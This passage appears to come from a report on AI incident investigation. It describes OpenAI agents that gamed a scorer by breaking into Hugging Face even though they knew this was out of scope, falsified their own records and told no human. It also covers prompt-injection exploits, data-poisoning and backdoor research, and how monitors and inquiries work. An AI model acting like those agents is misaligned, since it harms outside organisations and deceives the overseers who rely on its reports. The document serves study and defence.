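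Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce the expected answer to any task. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym, and they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained an answer and to reject it if they had cheated. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face largely because they hoped to find information there that would help them fool the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how the agents obtained their answers.

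METR had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The system found signs of interest in the scorer in 97 of them, and in solutions or records of other agents' work in 89. When it had to choose one main motive per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 percent and solutions or records for about 30 percent. METR did not have time to check these results closely and found the two motives hard to separate. The evidence supports METR's reading more than Hugging Face's, but stealing answers was clearly part of the motive.

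The difference matters for prevention. If the agents were only looking for answers, OpenAI could make another break-in less likely by keeping answers off the internet. If they were trying to get a passing score on impossible tasks, it would help more to remove those tasks or give agents credit for correctly reporting that a task is impossible.

The agents also knew they were exceeding their task. Many wrote that Hugging Face was out of scope and some asked whether the attack was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent soon joined in. One agent called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset because it considered this social engineering (tricking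 people into giving access). In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found only three to six agents that considered telling a human what was going on, and none of them did.

The incident differs from the January test in which Claude apparently mistook an outside organisation's machine for part of the exercise. A better description of that test's limits might have stopped Claude, but OpenAI's agents understood the limits of theirs and carried on. Two agents can therefore do the same thing to a victim for different reasons, which the victim's logs may not show. Some behaviour recurs across companies. METR notes that agents from other developers have also set up improvised message boards.

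### The terms of the outside inquiry

METR agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July, the day after it published its proposal for such inquiries. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood then worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, rather than the two originally planned.

A two-day inquiry would have missed that some of its own evidence was unreliable. The investigators first worked with transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, about 285 by the end of the first visit. OpenAI later found that these covered only about 30 percent of the relevant activity. It invited the investigators back twice in August, and on the last visit it gave them a set that covered over 90 percent. They learned only then that agents had falsified parts of their own records, and they found small tests of this in about 7 percent of the transcripts.

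The agreement limited the inquiry to seven questions, including one from OpenAI about whether the benchmark had contributed. Besides the exclusions already mentioned, it left out three subjects METR had proposed: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims, so it has not confirmed OpenAI's account of the faulty rewards.

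OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except a description of the inquiry's scope and terms. OpenAI allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased the rest. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from the cases the report marks. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

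METR needed that access because it had more than a thousand very long transcripts to review in six days, too many for people to read. It gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents wrote over a thousand pages and made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and once failed to make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as routine testing. METR found no case in which the model lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed. The broad findings on the number of agents and messages seem solid. Judgements about motive deserve more caution,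 and a different company's model could have checked them.

OpenAI's containment also limited the investigation. The company had cut off access to the research model and said that even its own researchers couldn't use it. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just broken into two companies' systems, but it meant investigators could study records of what the model had done but couldn't test what else it might do. They could have run some of those tests on a secure, isolated computer.

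An inquiry's independence is open to question when the company under investigation sets its limits, supplies its evidence and edits its report. METR partly concedes this, as it did in its *Frontier Risk Report*. It says it knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions on the seven questions, and praises OpenAI for letting outsiders in early and answering their data requests.

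The report includes findings that OpenAI probably didn't like publishing, such as how many agents joined the attack and that they knew it was out of bounds. This supports METR's claim that it reached its own conclusions. But METR had little say over which questions it could ask. An air accident authority, by contrast, can investigate without the airline's invitation and can look into training and management if the evidence leads there.

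### OpenAI's misalignment protocol

OpenAI concluded that agents can behave in new ways that do "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". The events of June and July support this. Security staff saw the scanning and the stolen administrator access, but the people who understood reward hacking were on other teams, and each group might have recognised part of the problem.

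OpenAI is adding a misalignment protocol to its existing plan for AI safety incidents. The protocol will list behaviour that staff must escalate, including attempts to bypass a boundary or another organisation's security, and unauthorised coordination between agents. It will also name the teams that must take part and set out who may pause a test, isolate a system or approve a restart. A rule on restarts would have been useful on 7 July, when OpenAI resumed its evaluations after fixing the package service, because someone from an alignment team might have asked whether the agents would try again.

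OpenAI is also extending its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning to training and testing. When a monitor raises a serious alarm, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. For a system that can attack other companies, this is a better default than the one on 27 June, when the test continued because nobody saw a reason to stop it.

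The rule will work only if the alarms are fairly accurate. Staff who have to stop important experiments several times a day for false alarms will soon find reasons to dismiss alarms. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company improved its searches after learning what to look for. A fairer test would use misbehaviour that the monitor's designers haven't seen.

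The published plan includes notifying affected organisations where appropriate. It does not commit OpenAI to bringing in outside investigators after the next incident, so METR or anyone else would have to negotiate access again.

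## Who or what is at fault when an attacker exploits a design flaw?

Nobody ordered OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, but in other incidents a person deliberately attacks an AI system and succeeds only because of how its developer built it. These mixed-cause incidents require both a deliberate act and a flaw or spontaneous behaviour of the system. The flaw is often latent, like the conditions Reason described in hospitals, and may be in a product for months before anyone exploits it.

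### The confused deputy

Prompt injection works because an AI assistant receives both an employee's request and a stranger's email as text, and has no fully reliable way to tell which parts are instructions. If the assistant can also search the company's files and send messages, it will sometimes use the employee's access to follow the stranger's instructions.

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025) uses the name "lethal trifecta" for three features that together let an attacker steal data through an AI assistant: access to private data, exposure to text an attacker can write, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft. But people buy these assistants to read their mail, use their files and act for them, so removing any of the three makes the product less useful.

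Computer security has long called a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning that it has authority of its own and can be led to use it for someone who lacks that authority. In the textbook example, a compiler, which turns source code into working software, had permission to write to a company's billing file. A user without that permission told the compiler to save some output to that file, and the compiler overwrote the bills. The user stole no password, and the compiler did what it was built to do, but it had no way to track whose permission applied to which request.

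Programmers can fix an ordinary deputy, a program that acts on others' requests, by making it check the requester's permission each time. This is harder with a language model because requests reach it mixed in with other text. A check is more dependable outside the model, in the software that carries out its actions.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that Google searched an archive that gathers 2 to 3 billion web pages a month and found that malicious hidden instructions for AI systems rose 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Google also found pranks, such as an instruction to tweet like a bird, and helpful instructions, such as one to remind people to check facts. An agent that obeys the prank has the same flaw a thief would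 exploit, even though nobody has attacked it.

### Two tests and four types of incident

Two questions help to separate the attacker's contribution from the flaw's:

- Would the harm have occurred without the attacker?
- Would the attack have worked without the flaw?

| Harm without the attacker? | Attack without the flaw? | Type of incident | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Attack | Remove the attacker and look for other victims |
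| Yes | No | Flaw | Contain the harm, investigate openly and warn others who run the same system |
| No | No | Mixed cause | Remove the attacker and investigate the design, and finish both before closing the case |
| Yes | Yes | Two sufficient causes | Open two cases, because repairing one cause leaves the other in place |

The bank incident was an attack because the intruder had an employee's login and could have copied customer records even if the chatbot had worked perfectly. The clinic incident was due to a flaw, since the chatbot mixed up patients' sessions whenever it was busy. That would still be true if a vandal had caused a mix-up on an evening when ordinary traffic would have done the same. If an intruder with a stolen password had copied the clinic's records in the same week that the bug was showing them to strangers, the intrusion and the bug would each have been a sufficient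 cause of the exposure.

Almost every attack uses some weakness. The bank, for example, could have required a second proof of identity at login. If every imaginable improvement counts as a missing safeguard, every attack becomes a mixed-cause incident and the test is useless. It seems reasonable to count a flaw only if the developer could realistically have built the system another way, with drawbacks its users would accept. People will disagree about whether that was possible, but they can at least argue about a specific alternative.

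The tests identify causes but don't divide blame into shares. If the harm required both the attacker and the flaw, it makes little sense to say that the attacker caused 60 percent of it. The attacker is to blame for the theft, the developer is responsible for a decision it could have made differently, and neither excuses the other. For prevention, the developer's part usually matters more, because a developer can change its design but can't choose who attacks it.

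### Three incidents that needed both

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's email and documents. An attacker could have used an email to make Copilot pass on private data without the recipient clicking on anything. Any data in Copilot's context, the material available to it for its answer, was at risk. The flaw received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The Aim Labs researchers who found it told Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft completed a patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

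Aim Labs published its findings in June. Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild and customers did not need to do anything (SC Media, *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*). No customer is known to have been harmed, although outsiders have to rely on Microsoft's account for this.

The tests can still be applied to the potential theft. It could not have happened without someone to write the email, or if Copilot had kept a stranger's text from influencing what it did with private files. The answer to both tests is no, so EchoLeak was a mixed-cause vulnerability.

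Microsoft and the researchers stress different parts of the problem. Microsoft's description, quoted in TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, is "AI command injection" by an "unauthorized attacker". The researchers objected to a design that let an "underprivileged" email have anything to do with privileged data. Microsoft's wording suggests filtering out malicious commands, whereas the researchers' objection suggests limiting what Copilot can do once a stranger's text is present. Ezell and colleagues similarly attribute a single prompt injection to both a system factor (poor screening of inputs) and a contextual factor (a hostile web page), and note that different people may be able to fix each.

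In July 2025, an outsider exploited a flaw in how Amazon released its coding assistant, Amazon Q. The Q extension for a popular code editor had nearly one million installs when the outsider planted data-wiping code in it, according to TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked*. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, explained in *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) that an access token had overly broad permissions. The outsider used the token to add code to the public repository, and the release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

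The code reached customers, but a syntax error kept it from running. AWS credits that error, rather than any safeguard, with preventing damage. The attacker had wanted to expose Amazon's "AI security theater", according to BeyondMachines, so the error may have been deliberate. The incident required both an attacker to supply the malicious code and a poorly limited token that let the attacker add it.

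In 2026, attackers harmed Instagram users by taking over their accounts through Meta's AI support assistant. The assistant, launched in March, had a tool that could send password reset links to users who were locked out, but the system did not check that the email address a person gave belonged to the account. The takeovers began on 17 April, and Meta discovered the problem on 31 May. Meta counted 20,225 affected accounts, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta’s AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026). The true number may be lower. In its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta calls its count of 37 users in that state an upper bound because some owners may have reset their own passwords.

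The attack would have failed if the check had worked. Nobody would have hijacked accounts on this scale without attackers, though an honest user who mistyped a username might have received a link to a stranger's account. The tests therefore work best when applied to one harm at a time.

Meta wrote that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and attributed the failure to a bug in "a separate code path". That may be true of the code, but a confused deputy often functions as intended. Meta gave an automated tool the power to open people's accounts and relied on another component to check who was asking. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted in Krebs on Security (2026), compares such chatbots to human support staff, whom attackers also talk into granting access. A company can guard against this by limiting what staff and chatbots may do on their own authority.

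### Whether the security process already covers design

In a mixed-cause incident, responders can easily stop investigating once they have dealt with the attacker. They block the accounts, cancel the stolen credentials and close the case. They may never ask why the assistant could read a stranger's text and private files together, because a product team they don't direct makes that decision. The design then stays the same, and another attacker can exploit it by writing new text.

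Security specialists can fairly reply that their profession already examines design. Researchers report vulnerabilities privately so that developers can fix them, and companies look for root causes after an incident. The cases largely support this reply. Aim Labs got EchoLeak fixed without waiting for a victim. AWS at first described the Amazon Q tampering as an "attempted" code change, but two days later it updated its bulletin to identify the faulty token and acknowledge that the code had shipped. Meta promised to repair the check before relaunching its tool and began reviewing similar account recovery systems on its other platforms.

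These reviews were better at finding particular faults than at questioning the general design. Willison had already seen the same pattern of theft in a dozen products before EchoLeak. A year later, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams had broken AI agents in ten days, using four different methods but exploiting what the article calls the same flaw. Developers can fix every product that researchers report and still release new ones with the same combination of access and exposure.

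Amazon Q had further problems. In October 2025, AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) acknowledged outside reports of prompt injection in which the assistant could run some commands without human confirmation. In June 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) disclosed that commands in a malicious project could run automatically once the user agreed to trust it. These faults were different from the one reviewed in July, so they don't show that the review was careless. But both concern how much the assistant may do with a stranger's material, which a review of one access token would be unlikely to cover.

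Meta's letter likewise describes a review of account recovery but not of whether a chatbot should have this power at all. In September 2026, *Hackare fick Metas egen AI att lämna ut Instagramkonton*, in the Swedish outlet Dagens PS, reported that Meta planned to offer the same function in more countries. That could be reasonable if the repaired check works and Meta has considered what else people could get the chatbot to do. Meta would reassure users more by publishing that reasoning.

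*Position* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for the gap. Researchers agree to delay publishing a vulnerability on the assumption that the developer can fix it. But many weaknesses of AI systems apply to nearly every model, and developers may be unable to remove them. It may also be impossible to prove whether the cause lies in the training data, a reused model or the code. That uncertainty makes it easier for each team to assume that another team is responsible.

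They conclude that applying existing methods to AI security is "doomed to fail", which is too strong for these cases, because Microsoft could patch a flaw, Amazon could replace a token and Meta could add a missing check. The argument applies much better to language models' tendency to follow instructions in whatever they read. No patch has removed that tendency, so developers have to decide how much access to give a system that has it. Bieringer and colleagues suggest demonstrating the cause of an incident on a second, public model, so that other developers can test their own systems without seeing the original. This would help most when many products share a design.

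A company could also treat the design question as a separate case, with an owner who can change the product. The owner would record which permission made the harm possible, why the system has it, and what customers would lose without it. Someone should then repeat the attack from a new account. If it still works and no complete fix exists, the company has to reduce the system's permissions or openly accept the risk.

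### A repaired flaw and an active attacker

A company can also make the opposite mistake and repair the design while an attacker still has what they gained through the flaw. Cline, which makes a coding agent, nearly did this in February 2026. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) explains that in December the company had set up an AI system to sort problem reports. Anyone could submit a report, and the system could run commands. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the danger of prompt injection on 1 January, but Cline did not deal with his report until he published the weakness on 9 February, 39 days later.

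It then removed the AI sorting system within half an hour and began replacing its credentials. But it deleted the wrong token for one of its publishing channels, and thought it had finished because the management page showed no active tokens. On 17 February someone used the exposed token to publish an altered version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on users' computers. The version was available for about eight hours, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports roughly 4,000 downloads. According to Rizwan, OpenClaw is legitimate software and nobody took any user data. But those users had not asked for the agent, which had extensive access to their machines.

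The two tests classify this as a mixed-cause incident, but applying them would not have prevented its second half. Without the flaw, the token would not have been exposed. However, the attack still worked on 17 February, eight days after the flaw was fixed. Responders therefore also have to ask what an attacker can still do after the repair.

Cline had reason to suspect that someone had used the flaw. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* dates the attacker's first test reports to 31 January, more than a week before the repair. Rizwan also credits Khan's analysis with identifying indicators of compromise in the company's release system. Cline tried to shut an intruder out, but it checked a dashboard rather than the credential itself. It now tests whether an old credential has stopped working.

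The same post-mortem shows that a security review can examine the design decision. Cline permanently removed the AI sorting system, and any future automation of this kind will have read access but won't be able to run commands. Disclosure failed mainly because Cline did not address Khan's private report for more than five weeks.

Meta dealt with the remaining attackers better. Besides repairing the missing check, it cancelled the outstanding reset links and made the users of affected accounts prove their identity again. The repair alone would have left the hijackers in the accounts they had already taken. After repairing an exploitable flaw, a company should assume that an attacker already has everything the flaw exposed, and search its logs from the day the flaw appeared rather than the day someone reported it. For Cline that day was 21 December, and the company's audit of its releases after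 the attack went back that far.

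## How can deliberate data poisoning be told from ordinary bad data?

Cline could identify the day its flaw appeared and search its records from then on. A developer whose model has learned something harmful from its training data seldom has such a date. Suppose a health chatbot starts telling some patients to replace their blood pressure tablets with a herbal supplement. Three different causes could produce the same advice. The seller may have planted web pages so that AI models would learn to recommend the supplement. The model may have learned from enthusiasts and advertisers who never thought about AI. Or the developer may have added health forums to the training data to make the chatbot sound friendlier.

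Examining a model may not reveal whether its training data was poisoned deliberately. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) studied backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. The paper showed that nobody can distinguish planted examples from naturally occurring patterns without knowledge of how the training data is structured. For example, an image model that has seen huskies mostly in snow may learn to call any dog in snow a husky, and a saboteur could teach it a similar rule by adding a sticker to training photos of huskies.

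Every detection method must make an assumption about what planted examples look like. Khaddaj and colleagues' method assumes that the backdoor is the strongest pattern in the data, which may not hold if the poisoner is cautious. Investigators also need evidence from outside the data, such as who published a document and for whom.

### How few documents it takes

Researchers used to assume that a poisoner had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. For a large model, that would be an impractical amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute focused on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, mostly from the web.

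Researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training text to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training text.

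Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because it is easy to measure. In smaller experiments they also taught one model to switch from English to German and another to answer harmful requests, and again the number of planted examples mattered more than their share of the training data. More complicated behaviour might need more planted documents. They did not test whether a backdoor survives the later training that turns a model into a safe assistant, although *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites their study as evidence that it does. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened.

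A poisoner also has to get the documents into the training data. Carlini and colleagues argued in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023) that outsiders could do this through sources developers were known to use. They estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text. Souly and colleagues calculated that this would be about 0.27 percent of one widely used dataset.

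Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied whether attackers could poison training data through ordinary websites where visitors can add text. They simulated the attack without posting anything on real sites. They estimated that a random page in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, has about a 0.13 percent chance of carrying planted text into the final training data. The chance is low because most pages don't accept text from visitors and filters remove most of the rest. Even so, 0.13 percent of Common Crawl is more documents than Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3, the open dataset they studied.

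They then trained small models on text that favoured one company over a competitor. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the favoured company in 71.5 percent of comparisons, against 52.5 percent for a clean model. After both models were trained to follow instructions, the figures were 54.0 and 51.3 percent. This training generally removed more of the effect in larger models. A finished model may therefore behave almost normally even though its training data was poisoned.

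### Bad behaviour without a poisoner

Developers can produce equally strange behaviour by accident. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for instance by saying that AIs should enslave humans. This wider misbehaviour did not appear when the requests in the training examples explained that the insecure code was for a class. An investigator who searched the training examples for talk of enslaving humans would find none. A company could cause the same behaviour by unknowingly training a model on a batch of poor code it had bought.

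Model-generated data can be even harder to inspect. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) made a model prefer owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls, although the lists never mentioned them. The effect largely depended on the two models sharing a starting point, as they often do when a developer trains a new version on an older version's answers. OpenAI did this with the data that spread mentions of goblins among its models.

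Text about AI can also affect how AI behaves. In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained models on invented documents that described an AI cheating but never demonstrated how. The models became more inclined to cheat, though later training removed the most serious behaviour. The web has plenty of fiction and research about misbehaving AI, written by people who did not intend to cause misbehaviour. The cause may also be the training rewards rather than the documents. OpenAI's agents learned to get round limits because their rewards were faulty, without anyone planting text.

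Government propaganda is harder to classify. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports six studies of how government control of the media affects models through their training data. Models were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. That comparison is only a correlation, and other differences between the countries could contribute to it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media made up as much as 17.8 percent of web data in Uyghur. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) links the mix of political text in ordinary training data to models' political behaviour, without deliberate poisoning.

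A newspaper article that a government publishes to influence its citizens is bad data, but it isn't poisoning, because nobody published it to change a model. The same article, word for word, would be poisoning if the government had published it for models to learn from.

### The Pravda network

The best-known dispute over this distinction concerns the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites unrelated to the newspaper of that name. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), of the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard, reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and was aimed at chatbots more than human readers. According to The Decoder, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network and found that they repeated the false claims 33 percent of the time.

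Some evidence points to intent. The Decoder notes that one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, a small audience for so much publishing. Sadeghi and Blachez also quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told Russian officials that spreading their narratives could "change worldwide AI". But Dougan had reason to exaggerate, and his claim is weak evidence that the effort worked.

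In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) criticized NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, choosing obscure ones, and counting answers that identified a claim as disinformation together with answers that endorsed it. In their own test, they put 13 questions to four chatbots and collected 416 answers. Only 5 percent supported a false claim, and 8 percent cited a Pravda site, mostly while disputing the claim or calling it unverified.

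All 34 answers that cited Pravda were responses to narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological laboratories in Armenia. None of the 96 answers to three broader questions cited it. Alyukov and colleagues attribute this to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little, so that a chatbot finds mainly unreliable ones. They argue that successful manipulation would have affected answers to all kinds of questions.

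That argument is less convincing than their figures, because someone who floods the web with propaganda would also have most success where nobody else has written anything. Alyukov and colleagues answer that the network copies pro-Kremlin material on every subject and doesn't seem to target gaps. But such a network will still fill some gaps, so data voids and deliberate manipulation can both be part of the explanation.

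In the same study, Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, but it never cited a Pravda site. It may have learned the claims in training, found them elsewhere or guessed. A chatbot's citations therefore don't reliably show where its mistakes come from.

Most of this dispute isn't about training data. The chatbots could search the web, and a link to Pravda in an answer usually means that the chatbot found the page while answering. A developer can block such a site in a day without retraining the model. Later tests are also limited to what chatbots retrieve. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) found Russian state-attributed sources in 18 percent of 300 answers, but only two links to the Pravda network. It concluded that outsiders had too little access to data to judge whether large-scale manipulation was taking place. Kurek, Bonilla and colleagues designed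 a much larger audit of retrieval, with 10,000 prompts, in *The Pravda Network and its Impacts on Large Language Models*.

The most direct look at training data is *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which found about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. DFRLab predicts that these pages will almost certainly skew future models, citing the finding that 250 documents are enough to poison a model. But those 250 documents taught models to produce gibberish after a phrase that had no other use. The Pravda pages make claims about a war, and these are probably much harder to teach because many other documents contradict them.

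DFRLab couldn't test whether a model had absorbed Pravda material, because the model it used finished training before most of that material existed. It did get the model to reproduce an article by the Russian broadcaster RT almost word for word. It couldn't do the same with material from another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of that operation's pages. The evidence so far suggests that someone may well be trying to poison models through the Pravda network, and that its pages are available to developers who train on Common Crawl. It doesn't show that any model behaves differently as a result.

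### What investigators can check

An AI developer can examine much more than DFRLab could. Its investigators would probably begin with the bad answers and look for a trigger. If the health chatbot recommends the supplement only when a patient uses one odd phrase, but not a similar one, somebody may have planted that trigger. The search can take a long time because nobody can try every phrase. It can also mislead, since models sometimes acquire triggers by accident. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found backdoor-like triggers in image models that nobody had poisoned.

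Failing to find a trigger is weak evidence against deliberate poisoning. The planted text in the experiments by Graf and colleagues worked without one. A dishonest developer could also hide a trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that someone who controls the training can make a backdoored model look exactly like an honestly trained one. An outsider who only plants documents has less control over the training.

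The sources of the documents are the best evidence of intent. Investigators can check who runs the websites, whether they appeared at about the same time, and whether old pages suddenly gained new text praising the supplement. Careless publishers sometimes reveal their intent. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examined an influence campaign of 84 websites and found that 50 had published traces of the instructions given to the AI that wrote their articles. One trace recorded that the article had been made to speak positively of Putin.

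Checking whether bad data was planted deliberately takes fairly little effort if the developer has kept the address and date of every document, and is close to impossible if it hasn't. The usual mistake is to confuse coordination with poisoning. For example, a supplement company may run thirty websites only to sell pills, with no intention of influencing AI. Poisoners can also escape notice if reputable sites repeat their claims. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that Wikipedia pages and X's Community Notes had linked to sites in the network.

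Counting copies of the same text takes even less work, because developers already remove duplicates before training. But honest text is often duplicated too, as with news agency stories and press releases. A crawler can also create copies by visiting a page repeatedly, so the fact that Common Crawl archived the RT article at least 17 times in 2023 doesn't prove that anyone planted it repeatedly. The Pravda sites mostly republish material from state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), so a copy may have begun as propaganda for human readers. A poisoner can also evade a simple count by having an AI reword each copy.

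With access to the model and all its training data, investigators can also try to trace the bad answer back to particular examples. *Poison Forensics* (Shan and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that starts from a single known error. It sorts the training examples into groups, discards those it finds did not contribute to the error, and repeats the process until a small set remains. In tests, over 98 percent of the examples it identified were poisoned, and it found nearly 97 percent of the poison. But those tests used image and malware classifiers, which are far smaller than today's language models. Tracing examples in larger models takes a lot of computing power and requires rough approximations.

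Tracing may also lead to the wrong documents, because the model may have learned the seller's claims from an article that repeats them while debunking the supplement. Even when the method works perfectly, it identifies which documents influenced the model without showing whether they were written to manipulate it, and an honest enthusiast's blog can be very influential.

The strongest and most expensive way to test whether suspect documents caused a failure is to retrain the model without them. METR proposes similar retraining for other failures. The largest model that Graf and colleagues trained took about nine hours on four powerful servers, and commercial models are vastly larger. Testing a smaller model instead may exaggerate the poison's effect, because the smaller models in their experiments kept more of it after instruction training.

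Retraining without the suspect documents can also lead investigators to clear them wrongly. Suppose a poisoner planted 500 documents and the investigators found and removed half of them. The remaining 250 would have been enough in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, so the retrained model would misbehave as before. The investigators might then conclude that the documents they removed were harmless. If the behaviour does disappear, they have found its cause, but they still don't know whether anyone intended it.

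### Combining the clues

Investigators who find several clues can easily become too confident. Say that, before looking at the evidence, they think that one in 100 cases like the supplement is poisoning, so the odds are 1 to 99. They then find that the advice depends on a rare phrase, which they consider 20 times as likely if someone poisoned the data. They also find that the documents come from coordinated websites, which they consider 15 times as likely. All these numbers are illustrative. If the clues are independent, the investigators can multiply them:

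Multiplying 1 × 20 × 15 gives 300, so the odds of poisoning become 300 to 99, and the probability is 300/399, or about 75 percent.

A rare phrase and a group of coordinated websites may have the same innocent explanation. A supplement company that invents a slogan and prints it on all its websites will produce both. Once investigators know about the phrase, finding the websites adds little evidence of poisoning. Suppose the probability of poisoning was 1 percent before either clue was found, and the two clues together are 40 times as likely under poisoning as under ordinary bad data. The odds of poisoning are then 40 to 99, and the probability is 40/139, or about 29 percent.

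Both calculations use the same evidence, but poisoning comes out likely in one and unlikely in the other. The investigators should therefore look for a clue that the slogan can't explain, such as messages in which the seller discusses training AI models. They should also start from a realistic estimate of how common poisoning is. If only one case in 1,000 is poisoning, even the independent clues would raise its probability to only 23 percent.

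### Acting before the answer is known

The developer can protect patients before it knows whether the data was planted deliberately. It can block the supplement advice, remove the documents and retrain the model, because text that gives dangerous medical advice doesn't belong in the training data, whoever wrote it. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a developer that excluded websites sanctioned under EU law, including the Pravda network, without having to show that the sites had changed any model. Graf and colleagues suggest filtering visitors' comments separately from the rest of a page, and checking pages whose comments change between crawls. Those precautions would also remove a lot of ordinary bad data.

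Filtering state media out of Uyghur web data, however, could remove more than a sixth of it, and the rest may be too little to train a good model. Continued clean training weakened the backdoor that Souly and colleagues studied, and instruction training removed most of the bias in the larger models that Graf and colleagues tested. DFRLab's claim that only a full retrain can remove poison once a model has absorbed it may therefore be too pessimistic. A developer could try further training before a full retrain, then repeat the test that revealed the problem.

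How the developer warns others depends on whether the bad data was planted deliberately. If it was, other developers that use the same crawl have probably collected it too, and the poisoner may move to new websites after a public announcement. It would make sense to send those developers the list of websites privately and publish it once they have checked their data. If the cause was a badly chosen set of health forums, the developer has no such reason to delay publication.

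The developer also has a reason to keep its detection methods secret only if a poisoner might adapt to them. Even then, the reason is weaker than it would be against an intruder, because a poisoner can't change documents already in the developer's archive, so secrecy helps mainly against poisoned documents added later. Souly and colleagues made a similar point when they explained why they published their results. They noted that the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first, and the defender can inspect them afterwards.

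A public accusation needs much stronger evidence than a private warning. At 29 percent, the supplement seller probably did not poison the data, even if its product is bad. An accusation also benefits the developer by drawing attention away from the developer's own choice of data. Microsoft, for instance, blamed a coordinated attack when its chatbot Tay began posting abuse in 2016.

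## What did the record show when companies blamed attackers, users or rogue staff?

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 to study how a chatbot could learn conversation. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, the company suspended the account within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets. Many were racist or praised Hitler. Peter Lee, Microsoft's vice president for research, blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability.

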